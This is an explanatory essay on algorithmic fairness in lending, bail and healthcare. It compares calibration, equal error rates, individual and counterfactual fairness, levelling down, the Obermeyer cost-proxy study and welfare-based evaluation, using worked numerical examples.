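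Base-rate tracking also requires scores to differ when base rates differ. One objection, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that fairness sometimes means ignoring real differences. For example, airports scan everyone's bags, although some passengers are more likely than others to carry something forbidden. Eva could answer that this is a rule about how to treat passengers, which an accurate estimate of their risk need not change.

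### Are people any better at it?

An imperfect system may still be fairer than the officials it would replace if they make more mistakes. The best-known evidence is *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), in which Jon Kleinberg and colleagues trained an algorithm on bail cases from New York City. They estimated that it could cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people than the judges did, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in crime. Crime in this study mainly meant failing to appear in court. They also found that the algorithm could achieve such gains while reducing racial disparities.

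These were simulations, and nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if released. The study dealt with this partly by comparing lenient judges with strict ones. It compared judges with an algorithm that decided alone, but courts usually give the algorithm's score to a judge, who may ignore it.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues describe two earlier field studies of officials who did use such tools. In a randomised trial, Philadelphia's probation and parole department found that a risk tool reduced the burden on parolees without significantly increasing reoffending. In Virginia, researchers randomly chose pretrial agencies to adopt guidelines based on a risk tool. Those agencies were nearly twice as likely to release defendants, and the people they released were less risky on average than those released elsewhere.

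In a later trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, the court received the results of a simple points-based risk tool in randomly chosen cases. Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues reported in *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (2024) that the tool's recommendations did not make cash bail decisions more accurate, and that following the tool alone would generally have been worse than leaving the decision to the judge. Prediction can beat human judgment, but whether it does depends on the tool and the setting. A lender that defends its system as more accurate than its loan officers would need to compare the two on its own applicants.

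### Redlining with calibrated scores

Scores can be calibrated without being accurate, and a lender can exploit this. Redlining is the illegal practice of denying loans to people because of where they live, which US banks historically used to avoid lending to black applicants. Corbett-Davies and Goel show how a bank could do something similar with calibrated scores.

Suppose the lender ignores everything about its applicants except whether they live in the north or south of the city. Most of group A lives in the north, and most of group B lives in the south. Within each area, the two groups repay at the same rate.

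| | Group A: applicants | Group A: would repay | Group B: applicants | Group B: would repay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North (score 70%) | 800 | 560 | 200 | 140 |
| South (score 20%) | 200 | 40 | 800 | 160 |

The scores are perfectly calibrated in both groups and track base rates. With a 50% threshold, the lender approves everyone in the north and nobody in the south. It now refuses 160 of the 300 good borrowers in group B, up from 60 when it used their full records. In group A, it refuses 40 of the 600 good borrowers, down from 120. The impact ratio falls from 0.68 to 0.25.

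If a default costs the lender as much as a repaid loan earns, the scheme cuts its profit from 500 times the earnings on one loan to 400 times, and its overall accuracy from 80% to 75%. People who equate fairness with accuracy can therefore condemn the scheme, because the lender ignored good evidence about individuals. Corbett-Davies and Goel offer the example as a reason to distrust calibration as a test and to insist on the best available estimates.

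The same trick can protect a favoured group. Corbett-Davies and colleagues imagine an official who wants to release every white defendant and detains anyone whose risk score is above 30%. In both the white and black groups, 20% of defendants reoffend. The official gives black defendants scores of 10%, 20% or 40% according to their risk, but gives every white defendant a score of 20%. The official then detains the black defendants who score 40% and no white defendants, even though the scores are calibrated and the threshold is the same for everybody.

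An auditor who sees only scores and outcomes can't tell redlining from honest lending. To find it, the auditor has to know what information the lender had and left out. Calibration is also easy to achieve. Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt show in *The Implicit Fairness Criterion of Unconstrained Learning* that in many settings a model trained only to predict well will be calibrated across groups. Careless developers can do the same damage as malicious ones by leaving out an important predictor, and the demand for "the best evidence" doesn't settle how much they should have spent looking for it.

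### What a score means for one person

Supporters of calibration often say that it makes a score mean the same thing whoever receives it. Hu argues that it can't, because everyone belongs to many groups at once.

In Hu's example, an algorithm gives a score of 8, meaning an 80% risk, to equal numbers of people in eight categories defined by race, age and sex. Among people with this score, 80% of each race (black and white) and 80% of each age group (20 and 35) have the predicted outcome, but the figure is 92.5% for men and 67.5% for women. Emily is a 20-year-old white woman. Her score corresponds to a risk of 80% if we group her by race or by age, 67.5% if we group her by sex, and 70% if we group her by all three.

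Philosophers call this the reference class problem. A person's probability depends on which group we place them in, and there is no agreed way to choose the group. Testing more groups helps, but only a perfect predictor is calibrated for every group. For example, of the lender's 80 applicants in group A with a score of 60%, 48 would repay. Those 48 are also a group, and all of them would repay, so a score of 60% is wrong for that group.

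A defender might reply that the lender did those 48 no wrong, because nobody could have picked them out in advance. That seems right, but it doesn't help with Emily, whose sex was observable. Another reply is that calibration was only ever meant to hold for groups on average. Hu thinks this offers little comfort to the individuals being scored. Hedden's version is that miscalibration treats people differently "in virtue of" their group. Hu finds this no more convincing, because statistics alone can't show which of a person's many groups explains a bad score.

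Hu does not claim that calibration is worthless, and allows that it might be connected to fairness in some other way. The objection weakens the slogan about meaning more than the practice of using one threshold. A lender can still say that it used the best evidence it had and found no error in the scores of the groups it tested. That claim is more modest, and people may ask which groups the lender tested.

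### Whose predictions to improve

Better evidence costs money, so a lender has to decide which group's predictions to improve first. Suppose its model makes more mistakes in group B, whose members are systematically disadvantaged. The lender can afford to buy rent records for only one group, and the records would correct 50 decisions in group A or 40 in group B. If accuracy is all that matters, it should buy them for group A.

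Lazar and Stone (2023) would object, because they hold in *On the Site of Predictive Justice* that a model is just only if nobody could improve its performance for disadvantaged groups without disproportionately worsening it for advantaged ones. Buying the records for group B would make nobody's predictions worse, so by this standard the model is unjust until the lender buys them. They argue that sensors, censuses and medical research tend to work better for people who are already better off, and that models built on them help keep those people better off. One of their examples is exam-monitoring software that works less well on darker skin, partly because cameras are designed with lighter skin as the norm.

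The obvious objection is that 50 wrong decisions are worse than 40, and that each applicant counts equally. Lazar and Stone can answer that the shortage of good data on group B may result from past injustice, in which case the lender has a reason to correct it first. But they do not say how large a decline for group A would be disproportionate, and their principle depends on that word, so it will not settle hard cases.

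They also do not object to every gap. They see no injustice in Hedden's coin example, where the rooms differ through an innocent statistical quirk, nobody has anything at stake and there is no background of oppression. A developer therefore has to find out why a model does worse for a group. If group B's results are worse because more of its members are borderline cases, the lender is less to blame than if it spent years refusing the group's members loans and never learned who would have repaid.

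Lazar and Stone would leave the threshold to whoever has the authority to set it, and have developers test a model at a range of reasonable thresholds. With the lender's original scores, good borrowers in both groups are treated alike at a threshold of 50%, but most of those in group B are refused at 80%. A developer who tested both thresholds would know to look for data that could distinguish those borrowers from people who default.

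## The view that errors and benefits should fall equally on groups

Calibrated scores will do little to reassure a good borrower in group B whom the lender refuses at an 80% threshold. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica made a similar complaint about COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. Its reporters obtained the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, and checked who was arrested for a new offence within two years. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and the reporters counted anything above 4 as "higher risk". The counts below come from ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*.

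| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Rated higher risk, out of those not rearrested (false positive rate) | 805 of 1,795 (44.9%) | 349 of 1,488 (23.5%) |
| Rated low risk, out of those rearrested (false negative rate) | 532 of 1,901 (28.0%) | 461 of 966 (47.7%) |
| Rearrested, out of those rated higher risk (positive predictive value) | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

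COMPAS does not use race as an input, but black defendants who were not rearrested were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have a higher-risk rating. When ProPublica counted only scores of 8 or more as risky, they were three times as likely. In its *Response to ProPublica*, the tool's developer, Northpointe, rejected the charge of racial bias. It appealed to predictive parity, roughly the measure in the last row, on the grounds that a higher-risk rating was about as reliable for black defendants as for white ones.

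Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, later found that ProPublica had kept too many reoffenders in its two-year data. That mistake inflates the rearrest rates and predictive values but has little effect on the two error rates, because each is calculated among people with the same outcome.

Both sides were therefore quoting real ratios. The ratios conflicted because black defendants in the data had a higher rearrest rate. People who side with ProPublica need a reason to care more about the first two rows than the third.

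### Why equal error rates might matter

Any court that jails people based on predictions will jail some who would have done no harm. Supporters of equal error rates say that race should not affect who bears those mistakes. A defendant who would stay out of trouble has done all that anyone can ask. If that defendant's chance of a higher-risk rating is 45% instead of 23%, the difference comes from what other people did.

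People who favour a single threshold and those on ProPublica's side both want to treat like cases alike. The first group considers two people alike when the evidence about them is the same, while the second considers them alike when they would go on to do the same thing. The second comparison can only be made once the outcomes are known.

This view also needs a reason to compare races and not, say, left-handed and right-handed people. *Relative notions of fairness* suggests that if one employer turned away left-handers, we might find it merely irrational. If left-handers lost opportunities throughout society, handedness would start to matter the way race and sex do. One lender's mistakes about group B are worse if landlords and employers make the same mistakes about that group.

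Error rates can also expose abuses that calibration misses. The redlining lender's scores were perfectly calibrated, yet the lender refused 53% of the good borrowers in group B and 7% of those in group A.

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) adds an argument from incentives. A lender whose model works badly for a small group can refuse most of that group and lose little money. The good borrowers it refuses lose a lot and can do nothing to improve the model. If the lender has to approve the same share of good borrowers in every group, bad predictions cost it more money, and it can reduce that cost by collecting better data. Hardt and his co-authors describe this as moving the "burden of uncertainty" from the group to the decision maker.

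Babic and Johnson King (2023), in *Algorithmic fairness and resentment*, argue that fairness depends on how much a decision maker cares about people in one group relative to another. A court that minds jailing harmless white defendants more than harmless black ones will want stronger evidence before it jails a white defendant, so its lesser concern for black defendants results in a lower threshold for jailing them. Outsiders often can't see these thresholds, but they can count the mistakes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Babic and Johnson King treat a difference between groups in the ratio of false positives to false negatives as prima facie evidence of unfairness. On ProPublica's counts, COMPAS produced about 151 false positives for every 100 false negatives among black defendants, and about 76 for every 100 among white defendants.

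The words "prima facie" matter because a lender can hold everyone to the same threshold and still have ratios of wrong approvals to wrong refusals that are far apart in different groups. At a 50% threshold, the invented lender wrongly approves 80 people and wrongly refuses 120 in group A, while in group B it wrongly approves 140 and wrongly refuses 60. The equal-care argument may therefore end up closer to the single-threshold view than to ProPublica's, unless a mistake does more harm in one group than in the other.

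### Three criteria for groups

Hardt and his co-authors expressed the demand for equal errors as two criteria and compared them with an older one. Let *D* be the decision (1 for a loan, 0 for a refusal) and *Y* the outcome (1 for someone who would repay, 0 for someone who would default). Each criterion requires a particular probability to be the same in every group. The last two columns give that probability for the lender's groups A and B.

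| Criterion | What must be equal | 50% threshold | 80% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Pr(*D* = 1) | 56%, 38% | 48%, 4% |
| Equal opportunity | Pr(*D* = 1) given *Y* = 1 | 80%, 80% | 72%, 12% |
| Equalised odds | Pr(*D* = 1) given *Y* = 1, | 80%, 80% | 72%, 12% |
| | and Pr(*D* = 1) given *Y* = 0 | 20%, 20% | 12%, 0.6% |

In lending, demographic parity means approving the same share of applicants from each group. Equal opportunity requires only that applicants who would repay have the same chance of a loan whatever their group. Equalised odds requires this for applicants who would default as well, so both error rates are the same across groups.

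Hardt and colleagues object to demographic parity for two reasons. It lets a lender choose carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as it approves the same percentage of each. It also rules out perfectly accurate decisions. A lender that knew who would repay would approve 600 people in group A and 300 in group B, which fails demographic parity but passes the other two tests. Someone who thinks injustice caused that gap may not mind that a criterion rules it out.

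The pattern at the 80% threshold also appears in real lending data. Hardt and his co-authors examined about 300,000 US credit scores from 2003 and found that, among people who would not default, black people were much less likely than white or Asian people to qualify for a loan when everyone faced the same cutoff.

### Similar people, and the same person in another group

A group criterion does not guarantee fair treatment for any particular person. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) shows that a firm can satisfy demographic parity while treating individuals badly, for example by deliberately choosing unqualified members of a group to justify discriminating against that group later. The paper proposes individual fairness as an alternative, under which people who are similar for the purpose of a task should get similar treatment.

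To make this exact, they assume a metric *d*(*x*, *y*) that says how different two people are, from 0 to 1. The system *M* gives each person a probability of each outcome, and the distance between two people's probabilities must be no larger than the distance between the people:

*D*(*M*(*x*), *M*(*y*)) ≤ *d*(*x*, *y*)

(Here *D* is a distance, not a decision.) If the metric puts two applicants 0.1 apart, their chances of a loan may differ by at most ten percentage points. An ordinary threshold, such as 50%, can break this rule, because an applicant who scores 51% is certain to get a loan and one who scores 49% has no chance. The lender would have to make the chance of approval rise gradually with the score, with a lottery for people in the middle.

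Dwork and her co-authors acknowledge that justifying a metric is among the most challenging parts of their framework. They want the metric to be public, and suggest that a regulator could impose it or a civil rights organisation could propose it. If the metric is the chance of repayment, individual fairness will allow large gaps in selection rates between groups A and B. They prove that individual fairness guarantees similar selection rates only when the groups are similar under the metric.

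Counterfactual fairness compares an applicant with the person they would have been in another group. *Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning* (2024) explains that it uses a causal model and requires that the protected attribute have no causal influence on the output. Suppose an applicant in group B has no savings because lenders denied the applicant's parents a mortgage. If the same person would have had savings, and therefore a higher score, as a member of group A, the system fails the test, even if its data doesn't include anyone's group. But someone has to decide what the applicant's life would have been like in group A, and the lender's records don't contain that information.

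Causal assumptions are hard to avoid, though. Hardt and his co-authors imagine two cases. In the first, the most accurate score combines a person's own financial record with a stand-in for group membership, such as the languages spoken at home. In the second, it uses only income, which differs between groups. Scores, outcomes and group membership have exactly the same joint statistics in both cases, so both systems get the same result on any test of selection rates, error rates or calibration, although only the first looks like profiling.

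### Three ways to impose a criterion

A lender that has chosen a group criterion can act before, during or after training. *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?* (2022) cites work by Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders as an early example of changing the data first. One of their methods, reweighting, works like this:

1. Work out how common each combination of group and outcome would be if the two were unrelated. Overall, 45% of the lender's applicants would repay, so each group of 1,000 would contain 450 good borrowers.
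2. Give each record a weight equal to that expected number divided by the actual one. Good borrowers get 450/600, or 0.75, in group A and 450/300, or 1.5, in group B. Defaulters get 550/400, or about 1.38, in group A and 550/700, or about 0.79, in group B.
3. Train the model as usual, but count mistakes on each record in proportion to its weight.

In the weighted data, both groups have a base rate of 45%, so group membership by itself no longer helps to predict repayment. Selection rates may still differ, because incomes and debts differ between the groups. The scores will also tend to be too low for group A and too high for group B.

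The second approach changes what the learning algorithm is trying to do. Normally it looks for the model with the smallest loss, a number that adds up the model's mistakes. The developer can add a penalty, so that the algorithm minimises

loss + *λ* × (gap in approval rates between good borrowers in A and B)

When *λ* is zero, this is ordinary training. As *λ* grows, training produces a smaller gap but more mistakes. A developer can also limit the gap to a fixed maximum, such as five points. Both methods target the criterion directly, but they require access to the training process, which a deployer who bought the system may not have.

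Hardt and his co-authors adjust the decisions without changing the model, using only scores, outcomes and group membership. Suppose the lender uses the 80% threshold, because a default costs four times what a repaid loan earns, and now wants equal opportunity. At that threshold, it approves 432 of the 600 good borrowers in group A, or 72%. In group B it approves only the 40 people who score 90%, of whom 36 would repay. To match group A's 72%, it must approve 216 of group B's 300 good borrowers, 180 more than it does now.

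The next people in line are the 340 who score 60%. Approving all of them would add 204 good borrowers, which is too many, so the lender holds a lottery and approves 300. Of these, 180 would repay and 120 would default. Good borrowers in both groups now have a 72% chance of a loan. However, two people in group B with identical scores may get different answers, and everyone in group A who scores 60% is still refused.

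Equalised odds is harder to reach, since the false positive rate is now 12% in group A and 17.7% in group B. If the lender wants 12% in both, it can approve at most 52% of the good borrowers in group B. It must then lower the approval rate for good borrowers in group A to 52% as well. It could do this by refusing 140 of the people in group A who score 90% and approving 20 who score 30%. This is perverse, but it follows from the definition of equalised odds. Hardt and his co-authors acknowledge that an equalised odds classifier "must classify everyone as poorly as the hardest group". They recommend adjusting decisions only when the lender can no longer invest in better data.

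### Error rates depend on how risk is spread

Critics of equal error rates point out that the lender at the 80% threshold treated both groups the same way, using calibrated scores and one threshold. It approved 72% of good borrowers in group A and 12% in group B because most good borrowers in group A score 90%, while most in group B score 60%. An error rate averages over everyone on one side of the threshold, including people far from it, so it changes with the spread of scores even when the lender treats applicants with the same score identically. Researchers call this the problem of infra-marginality.

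Long's *Fairness in machine learning* gives a low-stakes example. A teacher grades two sections of a class, and 80% of the Bs the teacher gives in each section are correct. In section 1, 20 students deserve an A and 10 deserve a B, and the teacher gives 10 Bs, two of them wrongly. In section 2, 10 students deserve an A and 20 deserve a B, and the teacher gives 20 Bs, four of them wrongly. So 10% of the students who deserve an A in section 1 get a B, compared with 40% in section 2. A student in section 2 who wrongly got a B can complain about the grade, but Long thinks it would be a mistake to complain that the grading was unfair to section 2.

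Long also asks what would happen if a government used COMPAS scores to give cash to people at high risk of rearrest. Equal false positive rates would then require a higher threshold for black people, making the money harder for them to get. This is awkward for anyone who supports equal false positive rates as a way to protect a disadvantaged group.

One reply is that courts differ from classrooms. COMPAS predicts rearrest, which depends partly on whom the police arrest, so a spread of risk scores may reflect policing as well as people's conduct. Another is Lazar and Stone's point about poor data. If the lender could have identified group B's good borrowers with better records, the 12% figure is a fair criticism. But if those borrowers really are borderline, a lender that has to equalise error rates will bear the penalty permanently.

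On balance, the objection shows that unequal error rates do not prove discrimination. It is a weaker argument against using them as a warning, which is all that Hardt and his co-authors propose. They say their criteria cannot prove a system either fair or unfair.

In *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026) examined whether ordinary people share this view. They asked 85 participants about a hospital system that detects cancer in patients of "Race A" and "Race B". In one question, a model trained only on Race A was 88% accurate and a model trained only on Race B was 78% accurate. Participants rated the fairness of three final systems: one that was 88% accurate for both races, one that was 83% accurate for both, and one that was 88% accurate for one race and 78% for the other.

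Participants preferred equal accuracy when the separate models were equally accurate, or when they had no accuracy figures for them. When the separate models differed in accuracy by ten points, the system that kept the gap got the highest average rating, though its lead over the system that was 88% accurate for everybody was statistically weak. Participants were less tolerant of a gap when the race that got higher accuracy also had more training data.

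It is odd to rate a system as fairer because it misses more cancers in one race and helps nobody, and Tong and colleagues suggest that participants had anchored on the original figures. The participants were also not typical of the public, since they came largely from university mailing lists and data science groups, and most rated their own knowledge of machine learning as above average. They saw accuracy figures, not the spread of risk. The study is some evidence that technically minded people don't equate fairness with parity, but it offers little evidence of how a refused borrower would feel.

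Members of the public may disagree with each other. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2025) found in *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* that people's opinions of algorithms that favour marginalised groups differ with their politics, race and beliefs about who is marginalised.

### Equality by making people worse off

A gap between two groups closes if the worse-off group gains or if the better-off group loses. At the 50% threshold, the lender can reach demographic parity without helping group B, by cutting group A's approvals from 560 to 380, starting with the lowest scores. Good borrowers in group A would then have a 57% chance of approval, compared with 80% in group B, so the lender would no longer meet equal opportunity.

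Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call this levelling down and argue that it commonly results from methods that equalise a rate while preserving as much accuracy as possible. The lender's figures show why. If a default costs as much as a repaid loan earns, the lender can equalise selection rates most cheaply by approving 480 people in each group, which means adding 100 in group B and dropping the 80 in group A who score 60%. Dropping those 80 brings the rates together sooner but does nothing for anyone in group B.

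At the 80% threshold, the cheapest way to equalise opportunity is much worse. The lottery that gave group B 300 more loans turns a profit of 260 times the earnings on one loan into a loss of 40 times those earnings. If the lender instead approves only 80 of the 480 people in group A who score 90%, good borrowers in both groups have a 12% chance of a loan, and the lender still makes a profit of 60. A program set to maximise profit subject to equal opportunity would choose the second option and refuse 400 excellent applicants.

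Levelling down is hardest to defend in medicine, where equalising a system's cancer detection rates across groups could mean missing more tumours in the group it serves best. Mittelstadt and his co-authors add that levelling down stigmatises people, weakens solidarity between groups, and misses a chance to improve the position of those who were badly treated.

An egalitarian can answer that equal opportunity did not require the lender to hurt group A, and that the program did so because it was also instructed to protect profit. Sometimes taking from one group is also the only way to give to another. If the lender had money for only 940 loans, each extra loan in group B would mean one fewer in group A. Mittelstadt and colleagues exclude such cases, since they object to losses that produce no gain elsewhere. There may also be a political case for shared losses, because good borrowers in group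 A are likely to complain if the bank refuses them. Mittelstadt and colleagues consider justifications of this general kind but conclude that developers rarely do the measurement and analysis needed to support them.

They propose "minimum rate constraints", which set a floor for every group instead of requiring equality between groups. For example, the lender might have to approve at least 72% of good borrowers in each group. Group A already meets that floor at the 80% threshold, so cutting its loans would not help the lender comply. The lender has to improve its predictions for group B or lend to more people in that group. If it lends to 300 more by lottery, 120 of them will default, and the floor does not measure what happens to them.

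## The view that a system should improve the lot of those worse off

Advocates of equity care what happens to the 120 people who default after the lottery. They think we should judge the lender by how its loans affect people's lives, especially the lives of those who started with the least.

They also doubt that equal error rates within one decision can make up for what happened before it. Even a lender that knew exactly who would repay, and so made no errors in either group, would approve twice as many people in group A as in group B. If that gap exists because other lenders denied mortgages to the parents of people in group B, this lender would pass the disadvantage on to the children.

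*Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (Green, 2022) makes the same argument about courts. Black defendants in the United States reoffend at higher rates than white defendants, which Green attributes to past and present discrimination and not only to patterns of policing. Courts using a perfectly accurate risk tool would therefore jail a larger share of black defendants. The tool would look entirely fair, but its use would in effect punish black communities for conditions that others imposed on them.

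Green calls the usual approach "formal" fairness, because it treats like cases alike at a single point of decision. Under his alternative, "substantive" fairness, reformers first ask whether a gap between groups reflects a social hierarchy and whether the decision makes that hierarchy worse. If neither is true, the usual tests of fairness are enough. Otherwise, reformers should try to narrow the gap before people reach the decision, or reduce the harm to those it goes against, and only then ask whether an algorithm would help.

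Education, welfare and affordable housing could all narrow the gap in risk that affects bail decisions, since Green cites evidence that each reduces crime. Courts could also jail fewer people, whatever their risk. Several US jurisdictions have stopped seeking pretrial detention for misdemeanours and non-violent felonies, and Green reports that reoffending did not rise. An algorithm might then direct support to high-risk defendants or help clear old criminal records faster.

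This programme is more for governments than for software developers, and much of it is slow. Better housing, for example, would come too late to help a judge who has to decide on bail tomorrow. Green accepts that many of these reforms aren't achievable for now, and offers them as options that reformers can pursue separately.

The legal philosopher Deborah Hellman argues that individual decision makers have a duty not to compound injustice, even if they did nothing to cause the original wrong. For example, if other lenders unjustly denied a couple a mortgage, a lender that now refuses their children for having no savings adds to the harm. The duty gives the lender a reason to act differently, but other reasons may outweigh it.

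A lender would struggle to apply this duty, since its records don't show whether an applicant is poor because of injustice or bad luck. The duty is also narrower than equity. Someone who lost their savings in an earthquake has suffered no injustice, but an advocate of equity would still want to help them.

### Predicting cost instead of illness

American hospitals provide the best-known evidence that a system can pass a fairness test and still fail the people it is meant to help. Many hospitals run care management programmes, which give patients with complex needs extra appointments and attention from dedicated nurses. Places are scarce, so hospitals use commercial software to choose patients. By industry estimates, hospitals and insurers apply such tools to about 200 million people a year.

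*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used tools. The researchers had the tool's inputs, its scores and later outcomes for 6,079 black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients for its programme if they scored above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. The tool used a year of insurance claims, but not race, to predict how much each patient's care would cost the following year.

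It predicted costs well for both groups. At the median score, black patients went on to cost an average of $5,147 and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the averages were $35,541 and $34,059. The scores were therefore close to calibrated within each group as predictions of cost.

Black patients were in worse health than white patients with the same scores. At the 97th percentile, black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. They also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function, cholesterol and anaemia.

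Hospitals and insurers spent $1,801 less per year on black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the study had insurance, but insurance doesn't provide childcare, time off work or transport to a clinic. Obermeyer and colleagues also point to black patients' lower trust in the health system and to research on how doctors perceive them. A tool that predicts spending accurately will therefore rate a black patient as less needy than an equally ill white patient.

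To estimate the effect on the programme, they simulated replacing white patients above the cutoff, one by one, with sicker black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the black share of those above the 97th percentile from 17.7% to 46.5%.

In *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026) attribute that rise to replacing cost with a closer measure of need. But the figure comes from the swaps, not from a new model. When Obermeyer and colleagues trained models on different targets, the black share rose by less.

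| Target | Share of all costs among the top 3% of scores | Share of all active chronic conditions among the top 3% | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The choice of target is an ethical decision, even if the person making it considers it technical, because moving from the first row to the last nearly doubles the proportion of black patients. A hospital manager could defend any of these targets. Cost, for example, is easy to find in insurance claims, sick patients tend to be expensive, and the programme is partly meant to save money. An auditor who checked only whether the scores were calibrated for cost would have passed the original tool, which Ragnedda and Ruiu describe as "competently predicting the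 wrong thing".

Doctors had the final say over who joined the programme, but they corrected little of the problem. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that followed the scores and ignored race. If the hospital had enrolled the patients with the worst predicted health, the figure would have been 29.2%.

The tool's manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. Among them, black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Working with Obermeyer and colleagues, the manufacturer tried a new target that combined health with cost, and the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. The manufacturer did this without adding race to the model or imposing a fairness constraint.

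Even a better target, such as a count of diagnoses, can be flawed. Doctors can only record chronic conditions in people who come to see them, so the count probably understates illness among patients with poor access to care. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* returns to the hospital case to examine how the choice of risk factors also affects who gets selected. Using past spending as a risk factor, for example, could bring back some of the bias that a new target removes.

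### Whose interests do fairness measures serve?

The hospital tool was fair when judged by what hospitals spend. Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, argues that most definitions of fairness have this problem because they take the decision maker's goal for granted. He imagines a company that promotes whoever an algorithm predicts will add most to profits. The algorithm passes over two black employees because it predicts that one will have children and the other will care for elderly relatives. An economist finds no discrimination, since the algorithm is maximising profit as intended.

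Kasy thinks most fairness researchers reason like this economist. They allow unequal treatment if it reflects a difference in merit, and they define merit as whatever the decision maker wants. In lending, equal opportunity and predictive parity both define merit as repayment. Demographic parity is an exception because it doesn't depend on repayment.

Kasy supports the argument with a mathematical result. Suppose a lender approves everyone whose chance of repaying is above *w*, earns 1 − *w* on each repaid loan and loses *w* on each default. Let *R* be the profit per applicant that it misses because it can't tell in advance who will repay, and let *a* and *b* be the shares of all applicants who are good borrowers in groups A and B. The gap between the two groups' approval rates for good borrowers can't be larger than

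*R* ÷ min(*w*, 1 − *w*) × (1/*a* + 1/*b*)

As predictions become perfect, *R* falls to zero, and so does the gap. Kasy concludes that profit maximisation implies fairness in this sense.

That conclusion depends on the predictions being nearly perfect, and the invented lender's are not. At the 80% threshold, *R* is 0.064, *a* is 0.3 and *b* is 0.15, so the formula gives a maximum gap of 320 percentage points. This limit is uninformative because no gap can exceed 100 points. The actual gap is 60 points, even though the lender is making as much profit as its evidence allows. Maximizing profit therefore doesn't guarantee equal opportunity, and providing it can cost real lenders money.

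The less mathematical part of Kasy's argument is more convincing. A lender could satisfy equal opportunity by giving borrowers who would repay the same chance of a loan in both groups, without knowing whether its loans leave anyone better off. Equal opportunity also excludes people who would default, although they may have the most to lose.

### Counting who ends up better off

Kasy would replace these tests with a method from welfare economics. The analyst estimates how well off each person would be with and without a loan, then adds up the results using a function that gives more weight to gains for people who have less. If welfare is the square root of wealth, a person whose wealth rises from 100 to 144 gains two units of welfare (from 10 to 12), while a person whose wealth rises from 400 to 441 gains one (from 20 to 21). Unlike a demand for equal rates, this method never favours levelling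 down, because denying loans to group A without helping anyone else lowers the total.

Giving more weight to people who are worse off affects lending decisions less than one might expect. Suppose a loan makes a borrower better off by 100 if they repay and worse off by 50 if they default. On average, a borrower with a 60% chance of repaying gains 40 (0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 50), while one with a 30% chance loses 5. If the lender has money for another 80 loans and can choose between applicants from both groups who score 60%, it can favour those with less wealth at no cost to itself. But approving 180 people in group B who score 30% would make them worse off by 900 in total, and doubling the weight on group B would only double that loss.

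It is hard to measure how much people gain. Kasy suggests comparing the later welfare of people who had similar data but received different decisions. A strict threshold makes this almost impossible, because everyone with the same score gets the same decision. A lender that held a lottery among applicants near the threshold would learn much more about how its loans affect people's welfare.

This information is needed even when predictions are good. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) compares two students who are equally likely to drop out of college. One is struggling with the work, and the other plans to leave to run a start-up with venture capital. Tutoring would help the first far more, but both would get the same risk score. The hospitals similarly assumed that the patients with the greatest needs would benefit most.

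A system can also shift burdens from an institution to the people it serves. Ragnedda and Ruiu point out that a system may cut an agency's administrative costs by leaving applicants with more delays, paperwork and appeals. A full account of who gains would include the time applicants lose.

### Better predictions or more places

An agency that wants to help the worst-off can improve its predictions or help more people. Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, offer a way to compare the two. Suppose an employment office wants to find the jobseekers who will be out of work longest, and can screen only some of those who register. Its success, *V*, is the share of the people it is looking for that it manages to screen. They define the prediction-access ratio as

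(increase in *V* from more screening) ÷ (increase in *V* from better prediction)

If the ratio is 2, the office should expand screening unless doing so costs more than twice as much as improving the model.

They first work out the ratio for outcomes and errors that follow a bell curve. Suppose the model explains between 15% and 85% of the variation in outcomes, and the office can screen no more people than it is looking for. Then screening an extra 1% of jobseekers generally finds at least as many of the worst-off as explaining an extra 1% of the variation. Improving prediction is most valuable when the model explains almost nothing or is already close to perfect.

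Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues then tried the idea on German records of 274,515 jobseekers. They trained a model on people who became unemployed in 2010 and 2011 and tested it on people who became unemployed in 2015. The model explained 15% of the variation in how long people stayed unemployed, which is typical of such systems. About 15% of unemployment spells lasted more than a year, the German definition of long-term unemployment.

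| Share of jobseekers the office can screen | Long-term unemployed found at random | Found by the model | Found by a perfect model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 28% | about 67% |
| 25% | 25% | 56% | 100% |

The model clearly beats chance, but if the office can screen only 10% of jobseekers, it misses most of the people who need help. To find three-quarters of those who need help, the office would have to screen about 40% of jobseekers. A perfect model would do much better, but no one knows how to build one.

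A more complicated model may not be worth the money either. A four-level decision tree that fits on one sheet of paper reduced the office's success by 1% to 8%. Caseworkers could understand it, and the office could spend what it saved on seeing more people.

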